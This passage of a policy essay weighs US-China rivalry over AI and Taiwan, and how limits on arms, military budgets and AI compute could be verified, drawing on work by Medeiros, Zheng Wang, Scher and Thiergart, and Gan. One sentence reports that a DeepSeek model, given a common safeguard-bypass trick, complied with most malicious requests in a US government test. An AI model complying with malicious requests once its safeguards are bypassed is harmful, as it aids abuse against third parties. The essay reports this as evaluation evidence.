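The US and China also depend on each other's AI models. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Airbnb, DoorDash and many American start-ups use free Chinese models, while Chinese researchers use American ones through foreign intermediaries. Both governments are moving towards bans on such use. MacCarthy proposes that independent auditors test every model for the same few dangers, whichever country it comes from, so that companies could keep using the safe ones.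 Both countries would continue to benefit from each other's models, though neither could do as much damage by withholding them as China can by withholding rare earths.

### Will the calm last?

Medeiros, who advised President Obama on Asia, thinks it won't. Writing before the Beijing summit, he argued that the two countries' interests conflict too deeply for friendly meetings to change much, and that China would use the pause to weaken the US position in Asia and eventually overtake it. He also expected American politics to bring back a harder policy. Trump might turn on China after a bad midterm election, or the Democrats might attack him for being soft.

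The political scientist Zheng Wang reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The G-2 Reality* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argues that after years of tariffs, technology bans and military competition, both governments are learning that they can hurt each other but can't win. He compares this to the Cold War, when both sides learned the limits of force from the threat of mutual destruction, though their rivalry continued. He expects "competitive coexistence", a rivalry in which neither side can win or withstand a long conflict.

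The nuclear comparison is the most doubtful part of Zheng Wang's argument. The US and the Soviet Union could not protect themselves from each other's missiles, and in 1972 they even agreed to limit their missile defences. China and the US, by contrast, can each hope to end their dependence on the other, and neither has offered to stop trying. Zheng Wang could reply that two self-sufficient powers would still be unable to conquer or exclude each other. That may be true in the end, but the years before then could be dangerous, because one country will probably become self-sufficient first.

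The drive for self-sufficiency doesn't settle the argument, since a cautious government would want its own chips or magnets on either view. Other events would be more revealing:

| Event | Would support Medeiros | Would support Zheng Wang |
|---|---|---|
| The truce expires on 10 January | It lapses, or the two sides extend it by a few more weeks | They extend it for years |
| One country secures its own supply | It soon imposes new controls | It keeps to the existing bargain |
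| One side tightens its controls | The other uses its strongest threat | The other makes a limited reply and keeps talking |
| The American lead in AI grows sharply | The US demands more from China | The US offers the same terms as before |

The early evidence is mixed. Trump's party lost the midterms, and the remote-access rule followed within two weeks, much as Medeiros might have predicted. But the Megaspeed affair explains the timing at least as well, and Xi still welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen, which fits Zheng Wang's view. China may also have chosen to be patient because it needs more time to build its own chips, as Medeiros would say.

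Zheng Wang describes the present better than Medeiros does, since both sides have stepped back each time the damage became serious. Medeiros is more convincing about the next several years, because the calm depends on weaknesses that both governments are spending heavily to remove. His fear that China will overtake the US is less convincing, because doing so would require chips that China can't yet make in quantity.

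### The case for a longer American lead

Anthropic published its argument for slowing Chinese AI on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing. The company says Chinese firms have the talent, energy and data to compete but too few chips, and that they have stayed close to American firms by evading chip controls and by distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It argues that stopping both could put the US 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Anthropic wants democracies to use that time to set the rules for AI before China's government can use it for repression at home and military advantage abroad.

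Anthropic also argues that a long US lead would make AI safer, because when rivals are level, companies release models sooner and governments are afraid to regulate them. It also says Chinese companies take fewer precautions. As of last year, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and expects them to go best when the US is far ahead.

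Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would profit from the policy. That is a reason to check its claims carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Ding rejects most of the argument. He notes that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has now moved to 2028. He argues that if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, the controls bring little benefit in time, and their long-term harms matter more. The controls push China to build chips that the US can't control, and they make cooperation on safety harder. Ding also doubts that a large lead would necessarily make AI safer.

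The commitment problem is also a difficulty for Anthropic, because a US lead of 12 to 24 months in a fast-moving technology is the kind of sudden shift that makes promises hard to believe. Anthropic expects the lead to give the US "significant leverage" over Beijing. Chinese leaders can foresee this too, and they would have good reason to obstruct the US before the lead grew, for example by withholding rare earths, instead of waiting to negotiate from weakness.

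A lead still has some value, because a country that is well ahead can more easily slow down and test its models. A US lead would also reassure China more if the US committed in advance to using part of it for safety, and let China check that it had. Without such limits, the policy depends on China trusting that a much stronger US would be generous.

### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on a threat instead of the promise. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres. If every major power believed this, none would gain by trying. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

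The idea accounts for the commitment problem, because it doesn't rely on a leading country's good intentions. But a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves step by step, so a government would have to guess which step was the bid for dominance. It might act too late or attack an ordinary project by mistake. Sabotage might only delay a project that could continue elsewhere, and an attack on data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

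The threat could also make both sides more secretive, since a country that feared sabotage would want to hide its most important work. And it rewards whoever acts first. In Fearon's analysis, no peaceful agreement is self-enforcing if striking first improves a country's chances by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that leaders often face such a large first-strike advantage, but smaller ones still leave less room for a bargain.

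Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to reduce these dangers by making clear what would provoke an attack and by being more open about their AI projects. Rivals who agreed to do both would already have two of the main parts of a treaty, a shared limit and a way to check it.

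## Taiwan, allies and domestic politics

A war between the United States and China would most likely begin over Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23.5 million people off the Chinese coast. China claims the island, and the US sells it weapons. The two governments can trade soybeans and warn each other about AI accidents without settling Taiwan's future, but neither will shrink its armed forces much while it has to prepare for a war over the island.

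### What each side claims

When the Communists won China's civil war in 1949, the defeated Nationalists retreated to Taiwan, and the People's Republic has never ruled it. China's government says Taiwan is part of China and other countries have no say in this. It says it would rather take over peacefully, but a 2005 law sets out when it may use "non-peaceful means". Global Times' *Historic China-Russia-US summit delivers a heavy blow to 'Taiwan independence' forces* (2026), which the Chinese military republished, calls Taiwan the first red line in any country's relations with China.

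American policy on Taiwan is deliberately vague. The US recognises the government in Beijing as the only legal government of China, and "acknowledges" Beijing's claim to Taiwan without endorsing it. It accepts any outcome that the two sides reach peacefully and that Taiwan's people agree to. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for sales of defensive weapons to the island but leaves open whether American forces would defend it, which officials call "strategic ambiguity".

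Taiwan's foreign ministry says that only the island's people can decide its future, and must do so democratically, according to Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition. In *Cross-Strait crossroads*, a set of papers from workshops that the Brookings Institution and RAND began in autumn 2025, Hass, Blanchette and colleagues report that 5 to 10 per cent of Taiwanese want unification at some point and 20 to 30 per cent want independence now or later. About 70 per cent would support independence if it didn't cause a war, and about 40 per cent would support unification if China became as democratic and prosperous as Taiwan.

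Kharis Templeman of the Hoover Institution argues that China can live with Taiwan's present autonomy and would go to war only over formal independence. The US and China can therefore both tolerate the status quo, but neither can safely say so. If the US promised to defend Taiwan, China might conclude that unification had become impossible and attack. If the US promised not to, morale on the island could collapse. If China gave up the use of force, Taiwan would be freer to declare independence. An accommodation requires each side to say what it accepts, but peace over Taiwan has depended on neither side doing so.

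An earlier attempt at a written bargain worked badly. In a 1982 communiqué, the US said it would gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, but the sales grew. American officials justified this by saying China had not kept to peaceful means, while Chinese officials saw it as a broken promise.

### Chips and war plans

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Templeman writes that the island's factories produce over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. The American lead in compute therefore depends on factories within range of Chinese missiles, and a war would probably destroy them. Templeman cites a conservative estimate that this would cost the US $2 trillion.

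Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues in the same collection that China also needs TSMC and so has a reason not to attack Taiwan. US export controls have already weakened that reason by keeping TSMC's best AI chips from Chinese companies, and it will weaken further as China builds its own factories. The US is also building factories, and the industry expects it to make about 30 per cent of the most advanced chips by 2032. Each country would then lose less from a war over the island.

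The Pentagon calls a Chinese attack on Taiwan its "pacing scenario", the case it uses to judge what forces it needs. Templeman says much of the planning and modernisation of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also focuses on Taiwan. He adds that if China no longer had to worry about Taiwan, it might build forces with global reach. Giving China the island might therefore not reduce Chinese military spending. A settlement would be more likely to save money if it left Taiwan's status open but convinced each government that the other would not change it by force.

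### Taiwan at the 2026 summits

The main dispute of the year was a $14 billion sale of American missiles, anti-drone weapons and air defences to Taiwan. According to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026), Congress approved the sale in January, but Trump has held it back and called it a possible "negotiating chip" with China. The Wire, an Indian news site, says in an opinion article the sale never reached Congress. The two accounts may describe different stages, since senior members of Congress review large arms sales informally before the government formally submits them.

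In Beijing in May, Xi warned Trump that the two countries could come into conflict if the US handled Taiwan badly. Trump said afterwards that he hadn't decided on a $14bn arms sale to Taiwan. Taiwan's government said the US had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*). Taiwan was still waiting in late October (eNCA, 2026, *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?*).

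China also wants the US to change its wording on Taiwan. For decades American officials have said they do "not support" Taiwan's independence. Xi wants them to say they "oppose" it, which would rule out an outcome the US has said it would accept. He pressed for this in Washington in September, but Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said American policy hadn't changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

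In Shenzhen in November, Xi said the US "must keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence". Xinhua then reported that Trump had said the US does not support independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, Chiu Chui-cheng, replied that the report appeared to be untrue and that the Americans should explain what Trump had said. A second Global Times article quotes a Chinese scholar who saw progress in Trump saying this publicly rather than privately. But if Xinhua's report is accurate, Trump only repeated an old American formula, without the word Xi wanted.

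Taiwan's parties disagreed about what it meant. Hsiao Hsu-tsen, a vice-chairman of the Kuomintang (KMT), the Nationalist party and now the main opposition, called Trump's words a warning to the government and said dialogue with China was the only workable course. Lin Chu-yin, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), said her party also wanted exchanges with China, but on equal terms and with dignity. China has refused official talks with DPP governments since 2016 because they don't accept that Taiwan and the mainland belong to one China.

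China may have offered something in return by reducing its military flights near Taiwan. According to The Wire, the flights dropped sharply from 27 February. When Trump postponed his trip to Beijing, 27 aircraft appeared on 16 March, and the flights fell again once the two governments had set a new date. ABC News says Taiwan's defence ministry reported a single sortie in the day before the Shenzhen meeting. The timing suggests a deliberate gesture, which China could reverse within a day, but a few dates are too little evidence to rule out other causes, such as Xi's purge of senior officers.

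### Five American proposals

Each of the five policy papers from the workshops recommends a different approach. Only Kavanagh's predicts lower American military spending. The other effects in the table are inferences from the papers' recommendations.

| Proposal | US military spending | Chinese military spending |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo (Templeman) | Little change unless China eases its pressure | Little change |
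| Stay out of a war (Kavanagh) | Lower, after the cost of moving forces | Uncertain |
| More diplomacy (Glaser) | Little change at first | Slightly lower if patrols shrink |
| Answer pressure with pressure (Sacks) | Higher | Probably higher |
| Promise to defend Taiwan (Turpin) | Higher | Probably higher |

**Keeping the status quo.** Templeman would continue arms sales and military training but avoid symbolic gestures, such as visits by senior American officials. He would also offer China a matching reduction in US military activity in the region if it talked to Taiwan's government and reduced its military pressure. That reduction is the only part of his plan that could save money. Critics say the status quo is already disappearing. Brookings' *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality* reports that no one in the workshops wanted to leave American policy exactly as it was, because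 China's growing power is changing the balance around the island.

Kavanagh argues that the US should stay out of a war over Taiwan, because the island matters to the US but isn't worth a war that could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side and turn nuclear. Under this proposal, the US would tell Taiwan that it must defend itself, but would keep selling it weapons. American forces would leave Taiwan and most bases in Okinawa for safer places further from China. The US could ask China for something in return. For example, it could offer to withdraw its medium-range missiles from Japan and the Philippines if China held fewer exercises near Taiwan.

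Taiwan would have to spend much more on defence. Going from 2.1 to 5 per cent of GDP would add about $23 billion a year, based on SIPRI's 2024 figures. Its parties were already deadlocked in early 2026 over a $40 billion special defence budget. Critics think even 10 per cent of GDP might not stop China. Polls show that people in Taiwan are much more willing to pay for defence, or to fight, if they expect American help, so the US withdrawal could weaken the defence it was meant to encourage.

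Kavanagh accepts that her plan might end in unification, by agreement or by force. She also concedes that Taiwan might seek a nuclear weapon, or that China might take the opportunity to attack. Workshop participants asked what the US would still defend, since the same reasoning could apply to Japan or the Philippines. Her argument is strongest on costs and less convincing on timing, because she would rather withdraw quickly and announce it later than wait for Taiwan to rearm. Her approach comes close to the outcome most participants were keenest to avoid, a gradual American withdrawal before Taiwan could defend itself.

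**Diplomacy.** Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund wants the US to organise other countries to discourage an attack, and to assure China that it would accept any peaceful settlement that Taiwan's people agreed to. China, in turn, could keep its forces on its own side of the line down the middle of the strait again, as it did from 1999 to 2019, and promise not to use force unless Taiwan sought formal independence. These steps would save little, and getting China to agree to them would be difficult, but the US and Taiwan could see at once whether China had taken them. Glaser also wants American cabinet members to visit Taiwan from time to time, but Templeman thinks such visits make it harder for China to believe American assurances.

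**More active denial.** The US already tries to convince China that an invasion would fail by helping Taiwan acquire mobile missiles and drones. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations says this does nothing about the daily flights, coast guard patrols and economic pressure that wear Taiwan down without starting a war. He would respond to each serious Chinese step with one that makes an invasion harder, such as sending more missile launchers to the region. He would also consider further export controls, so China could lose access to some chips because of a dispute over Taiwan's waters. Sacks admits that China could respond with more pressure. That could create a security dilemma in which both sides spend more.

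Matthew Turpin, a former White House official, thinks US ambiguity about defending Taiwan now invites attack, because Chinese leaders may take it for a lack of will. He wants the US to say it is willing to defend Taiwan, assign more units to the region and plan jointly with Taiwan's forces. Templeman fears such a promise would provoke the attack it was meant to deter. According to Brookings, supporters of clarity and of ambiguity disagree mainly about how Chinese leaders interpret American signals, and nobody has strong evidence on that.

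Glaser's small exchanges, combined with Templeman's matching reductions, look like the best start for a government that wants to spend less. They would save little at first, but they don't require either side to give up its claims, and either side could stop if the other cheated. Kavanagh's plan could save the US far more, but at much greater risk to Taiwan.

### Would the allies arm more?

Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia have defence treaties with the US. If the US settled with China without consulting them, they would have to consider whether it might bargain away their security next. They could then arm themselves or make concessions to China.

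The first possibility has some support in history. In 1971, as President Nixon was opening relations with China, the US withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, soon began a secret nuclear weapons programme, which he gave up under American pressure. Glaser and Sacks expect some allies would want their own nuclear weapons if the US let China take Taiwan. Kavanagh also expects Japan and South Korea to arm heavily, but she sees this as a benefit because it would relieve the US.

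Higher defence spending by US allies would shrink any global peace dividend. SIPRI's figures for 2024 imply that an extra 1 per cent of GDP for defence would cost about $40 billion a year in Japan, $18 billion each in South Korea and Australia, and $5 billion in the Philippines. The total of about $80 billion is more than three-fifths of what the US and China would save together by cutting their military budgets by 10 per cent. American taxpayers would still save money, but Japanese and South Korean taxpayers would pay more. China might also respond to a stronger Japan by reversing some of its own cuts.

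Four American allies in the region were strengthening their defences before the summits of 2026. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to use its forces alongside an ally's. The same month, South Korea confirmed a plan to raise military spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP. The Philippines has hosted an American missile launcher since 2024, and Australia is buying nuclear-powered submarines. A US-China settlement could still reverse this build-up if it also eased Chinese pressure on these allies.

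The diplomacy of 2026 has given the allies more reason to doubt the US. Since January 2025, Trump has declined every leaders' meeting of the Quad (the US, Japan, India and Australia), according to The Wire. After the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump and Xi also met Putin, Euronews' *Trump leaves China without meeting North Korea's Kim Jong-un* (2026) reported concern across Asia. Al-Monitor's *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026) described fears that the three might divide the world into spheres of influence. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London summed up the fear as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer", in Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

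The declaration the three leaders signed contained little to justify such alarm. Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. The allies worry more about what Trump might concede later, and their best evidence is the delay in weapons for Taiwan.

### Congress and the public

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment" and a betrayal of the United States, according to Reuters. His party had just won control of Congress. The attack fits Medeiros's prediction that Democrats would accuse Trump of being soft, but Schumer was objecting to a meeting that included Putin during the war in Ukraine. His criticism doesn't show that Democrats would oppose an incident channel for AI or a cut in tariffs.

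Congress could still make a settlement much harder. It can tighten chip controls by law, and it can vote money for Taiwan's defence, as it did for fiscal 2026. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But Congress can't easily force a president to deliver weapons he wants to delay, so Trump can bargain with the $14 billion package while he is in office.

American voters have become less hostile to China. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 33 per cent of Americans called China an enemy, down from 42 per cent a year earlier, though 77 per cent still had an unfavourable view of it. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 53 per cent wanted friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 per cent in 2024. But in a 2025 Reagan Institute survey, 60 per cent would support sending American forces if China invaded Taiwan. Voters seem willing to accept better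 relations with China, but perhaps not if Taiwan would be worse off as a result.

Chinese opinion is harder to measure, because people may be afraid to contradict the government. In surveys by Tsinghua University, the average rating of the US rose from below 2 out of 5 in 2024 to about 2.4 in 2025. The political scientists Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li found in a 2023 study that 55 per cent of Chinese respondents would support a full-scale war for unification with Taiwan and about a third would oppose it. Xi may therefore have more room to be patient than nationalist comments online suggest.

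### Who gains from the rivalry

American arms makers earn money from preparations for a war over Taiwan and have little business in China to lose. Members of Congress also protect defense contracts in their districts, as they protect military bases. Turpin, who wants the clearest American commitment, is a senior adviser at Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. This is a possible conflict of interest, though it doesn't refute his argument.

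Defense companies have mixed interests in a US-China settlement. A settlement that alarmed Japan and South Korea would bring these companies new orders. Boeing makes fighter aircraft for the Pentagon and would also build the airliners that China has agreed to buy. Nvidia and American farmers want access to the Chinese market, so there is also a lobby for better relations.

In China, the possibility of a war over Taiwan justifies the PLA's spending on ships, missiles and landing forces. Officers who have built careers on preparing for that war would lose money and status if it became less important. But the PLA answers to the party, as Deng's deep cuts in the 1980s showed. Xi has removed many of its most senior commanders since 2023, and in January 2026 the authorities put Zhang Youxia, the top general, under investigation. The PLA is therefore unlikely to block a settlement that Xi wants.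 The greater danger may be that frightened generals won't tell him how badly a war could go.

### After Trump and Xi

Much of the recent progress depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump must leave office in January 2029. Xi, who is 73, has no fixed term and no clear successor. The agreements of 2025 and 2026 are mostly statements by the two governments, and a new American president could drop them on the first day in office. China may already expect this, since the "three years" it gave for constructive strategic stability roughly match what remained of Trump's term.

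The US-China opening of the 1970s outlasted Nixon and Mao because their successors also benefited from it. Ronald Reagan criticised the terms on which the US had recognised Beijing when he ran for president in 1980, but kept to them in office because he wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. The two countries have no such common enemy today. Trade and the danger of AI accidents might give later leaders a similar reason to keep an agreement, but not necessarily an agreement that restrained them over Taiwan.

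Taiwan will also elect a new president in January 2028, a year before Trump leaves. A KMT president could reopen talks with China and make a settlement easier to keep. A DPP president might reject terms Taiwan had no part in writing, and China might then blame the US for failing to control the island.

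## What limits could be agreed and how they could be checked

The successors of Trump and Xi will have more reason to keep an agreement if they can verify that the other country is keeping it. The table lists limits roughly in order from the easiest to verify to the hardest.

| Possible limit | What the other side could check | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Warships, missile silos, bombers | Numbers, from satellites and visits | Use mobile or hidden launchers |
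| AI chips and large data centres | Size, power use, chip counts | Spread undeclared chips over small sites |
| Military budgets | Accounts, compared with visible forces | Move spending to other ministries |
| What AI chips are doing | Records and samples, with tools that are mostly unfinished | Disguise training as ordinary use |
| Warheads in storage | Very little so far | Keep some undeclared |
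| Human control of weapons | Almost nothing | Change the software |

### Promises about human control

So far the two governments have agreed on only one kind of limit on military AI, and it is the hardest to check. In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls the statement brief and non-binding, but rates it above anything else the two countries had agreed about a common danger since about 2009. That rating is too high, because Barack Obama and Xi jointly announced targets for greenhouse gas emissions in 2014. The Lima statement also required little change from either side. American policy already kept humans in charge of nuclear launches, and the Chinese Communist Party, which insists on commanding the army itself, had little reason to give AI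 that power.

Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen, according to Bessent. He told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", AsiaOne reports. These promises differ, because a drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first but probably not the second.

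Neither promise can be checked from outside, because a satellite picture doesn't show whether an officer has to approve a drone's target. An inspector who examined the software would learn only how it worked that day, and programmers could remove the approval step in minutes. Even if an officer's approval is required, the officer might have only seconds to accept what the computer recommends. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) is fairly optimistic about verifying some kinds of AI agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons.

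The promises still give officers and lawyers in each country grounds to object when someone proposes taking the human out of a weapon system. They also give diplomats a starting point for narrower questions, such as how much time a commander must have to decide. But military planners can't rely on the promises, so the promises won't save any money.

### Nuclear weapons

Trump, Xi and Putin signed a declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreeing to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they also repeated a sentence from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 summit, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia and four other nuclear powers had said the same in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The new declaration neither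 limits nuclear arsenals nor sets out steps towards doing so. Its other points include more oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court.

Trump told Fox News that morning that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that China had responded by asking whether the US would give up 2,000 of its own. He called that "a hard thing". By SIPRI's count for early 2025, the US had about 3,700 warheads available to its armed forces and China about 600, so after such a cut the US would still have nearly three times as many as China. Most of the cut could come from the roughly 1,900 American warheads in storage. But Russia had about 4,300 warheads, and the US seems very unlikely to make such a cut unless Russia does too.

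China has traditionally refused to discuss arms control until the US and Russia make deep cuts. Arms Control Today reported that Xi left this condition out of the remarks he published before the meeting, though one omission is only slight evidence of a new policy. If Trump's account is accurate, however, China now requires American cuts only for a deal, not for talks to begin. The last formal US-China meeting on nuclear arms was in November 2023, and China declined to hold another because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

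Washington and Moscow gradually learned to check each other's weapons. Their 1972 arms agreements relied on satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors from each country lived outside a missile factory in the other and checked what came out. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The two governments gave each missile and bomber an identification number, exchanged lists of them twice a year, and allowed 18 inspections a year at short notice. The inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design.

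The United States and Russia never let each other count warheads in storage. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China has never opened its nuclear forces to inspections like those under New START. Satellites would help. In 2021, American researchers found more than 200 new missile silos in China on commercial satellite images, but such images don't show which silos contain missiles.

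### Military budgets

Budgets are harder to check than missiles because each government decides what to call military. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council each cut their military budgets by 10 per cent. Western governments had good reason to distrust the Soviet figures. In 1989 Gorbachev disclosed that the Soviet Union was spending 77.3 billion roubles a year on its military, almost four times the 20.2 billion in its published budget.

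Since 1980 the UN has offered governments a standard form for reporting military spending on pay, equipment, construction and research, and China began submitting reports in 2007. The US and China could build on that form by agreeing which items both must include, such as coast guards, nuclear warheads and military satellites. They could make equal percentage cuts without settling the dispute over purchasing power parity, because each could measure the change in its own currency after inflation. They would need a common measure only if they wanted to limit one country's spending relative to the other's.

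The accounts would still be too uncertain to rely on alone. SIPRI's estimate of Chinese spending in 2025 is about $86 billion above the official budget, while a 10 per cent cut would be $34 billion. China could therefore announce the cut and move the same amount into items it doesn't report, and the US could do something similar with its classified programmes. A safer agreement would set limits on things that satellites can see, such as warships under construction, and use the accounts to test whether the totals are plausible.

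### Declaring and counting chips

A limit on AI has to apply to something inspectors can count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names compute as one of the most promising candidates, because developers can't build the most capable models without it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the US and China could begin verifying an agreement. Each government would declare its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors from the other side would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Governments could do this now, with existing technology, if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

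The inspectors would also have to look for undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because small sites are hard to detect by their power use. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A site with 5,000 chips draws 7 megawatts, no more than many factories. Engineers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so 20 sites of that size might do much of the work of the large one.

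Few factories make advanced chips, but tracking the chips would still raise problems. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip plants as well as to Nvidia's sales records. China would have to reveal how many good chips those plants produce, which is what American officials would most like to know when they design export controls. Chinese companies would also have to declare the chips they had smuggled, and would be unlikely to do so without an amnesty.

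Future chips could report their own location. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that arrives five thousandths of a second after the message was sent must come from within 500 kilometres. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem further away, but not nearer. The weak point is the secret digital key the chip uses to sign its reply. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

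### Checking what the chips do

A count of chips doesn't show whether a company is serving customers or training a forbidden model. One way to find out is to account for the hours the chips run. Suppose an agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the Biden administration's 2023 reporting rules. Suppose also that a data centre has 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

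- Together the chips do about 7 × 10²³ calculations a day, so they could reach the limit in 145 days.
- If the owner can prove what the chips did for 95 per cent of the time, the other 5 per cent would take almost eight years to reach it.
- If better methods cut the computing that a given model needs by two-thirds each year, the same model would need only a ninth as much after two years. The unexplained 5 per cent could then train it in less than 11 months.

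The agreement would therefore have to lower its threshold regularly, and the two sides would argue about how quickly.

The difficult part is proving what the chips did. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. This would require a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak companies' secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable in and out of a data centre to record a short digital fingerprint of all the data that passes. The fingerprint reveals nothing by itself, but it prevents the owner from changing the records later. An auditor could ask for the original data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it.

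Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that chips send when answering users' questions, but would be too slow for the huge updates that chips exchange when training a large model together. A one-terabyte update would take 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, and training may need one every few seconds or minutes. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the company's software. However, training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken the limit, and engineers are working on those for commercial reasons.

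The most thorough checks would come from the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a job used, and on what data, without revealing the model. A separate security processor could also sit beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. But China would not trust a security processor that only Americans had designed, and Chinese officials already worry about tampering with the H200.

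Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting two processors in each device, one from each side, which would lock the chip if their results differed. They think this might raise the extra cost from around 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. Inspectors from both sides would also watch the factories and take apart one in every thousand finished devices. This sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one doctored device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Sampling would therefore deter a large secret training programme better than the theft of a finished model, for which one doctored device may be enough.

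Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could fill some of the gaps, because a large secret project needs many engineers. Both would probably work better in the US than in China, where an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors could face prison.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Even good inspections may come too late if the time to react keeps shrinking. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop improving their AI while they continue safety research. If the follower cheats while the leader keeps its word, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The follower gets 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's discoveries, and has less left to learn from it as the gap closes.

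The longer a pause lasts, the faster a country can catch up by cheating, even though neither country's AI has improved. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so one that starts cheating in the second year has much more compute to use than it would have had at the start.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the model, each country values keeping the agreement at 2.5, cheating successfully at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. Inspectors discover cheating at random, at an average rate of m times a month, and the victim has w months to respond.

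- The chance that cheating goes unnoticed for w months is e^(−mw).
- Cheating doesn't pay if 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) is no more than 2.5, which means that m × w must be at least 0.383.
- Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. The agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
- The victim therefore needs at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months, to respond.

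| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the agreement is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering cheating, the period falls to 10.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the period rises to 25.5 months because the agreement is worth more to both.

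The follower in this example does little research of its own. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring. Both governments therefore have a reason to settle before China's chip industry catches up, regardless of which one expects to gain from waiting.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The more general result is that the time to respond shrinks as compute grows. In this model, it would stop shrinking if the two countries also froze their stocks of chips, but that would be expensive because the same chips serve ordinary customers.

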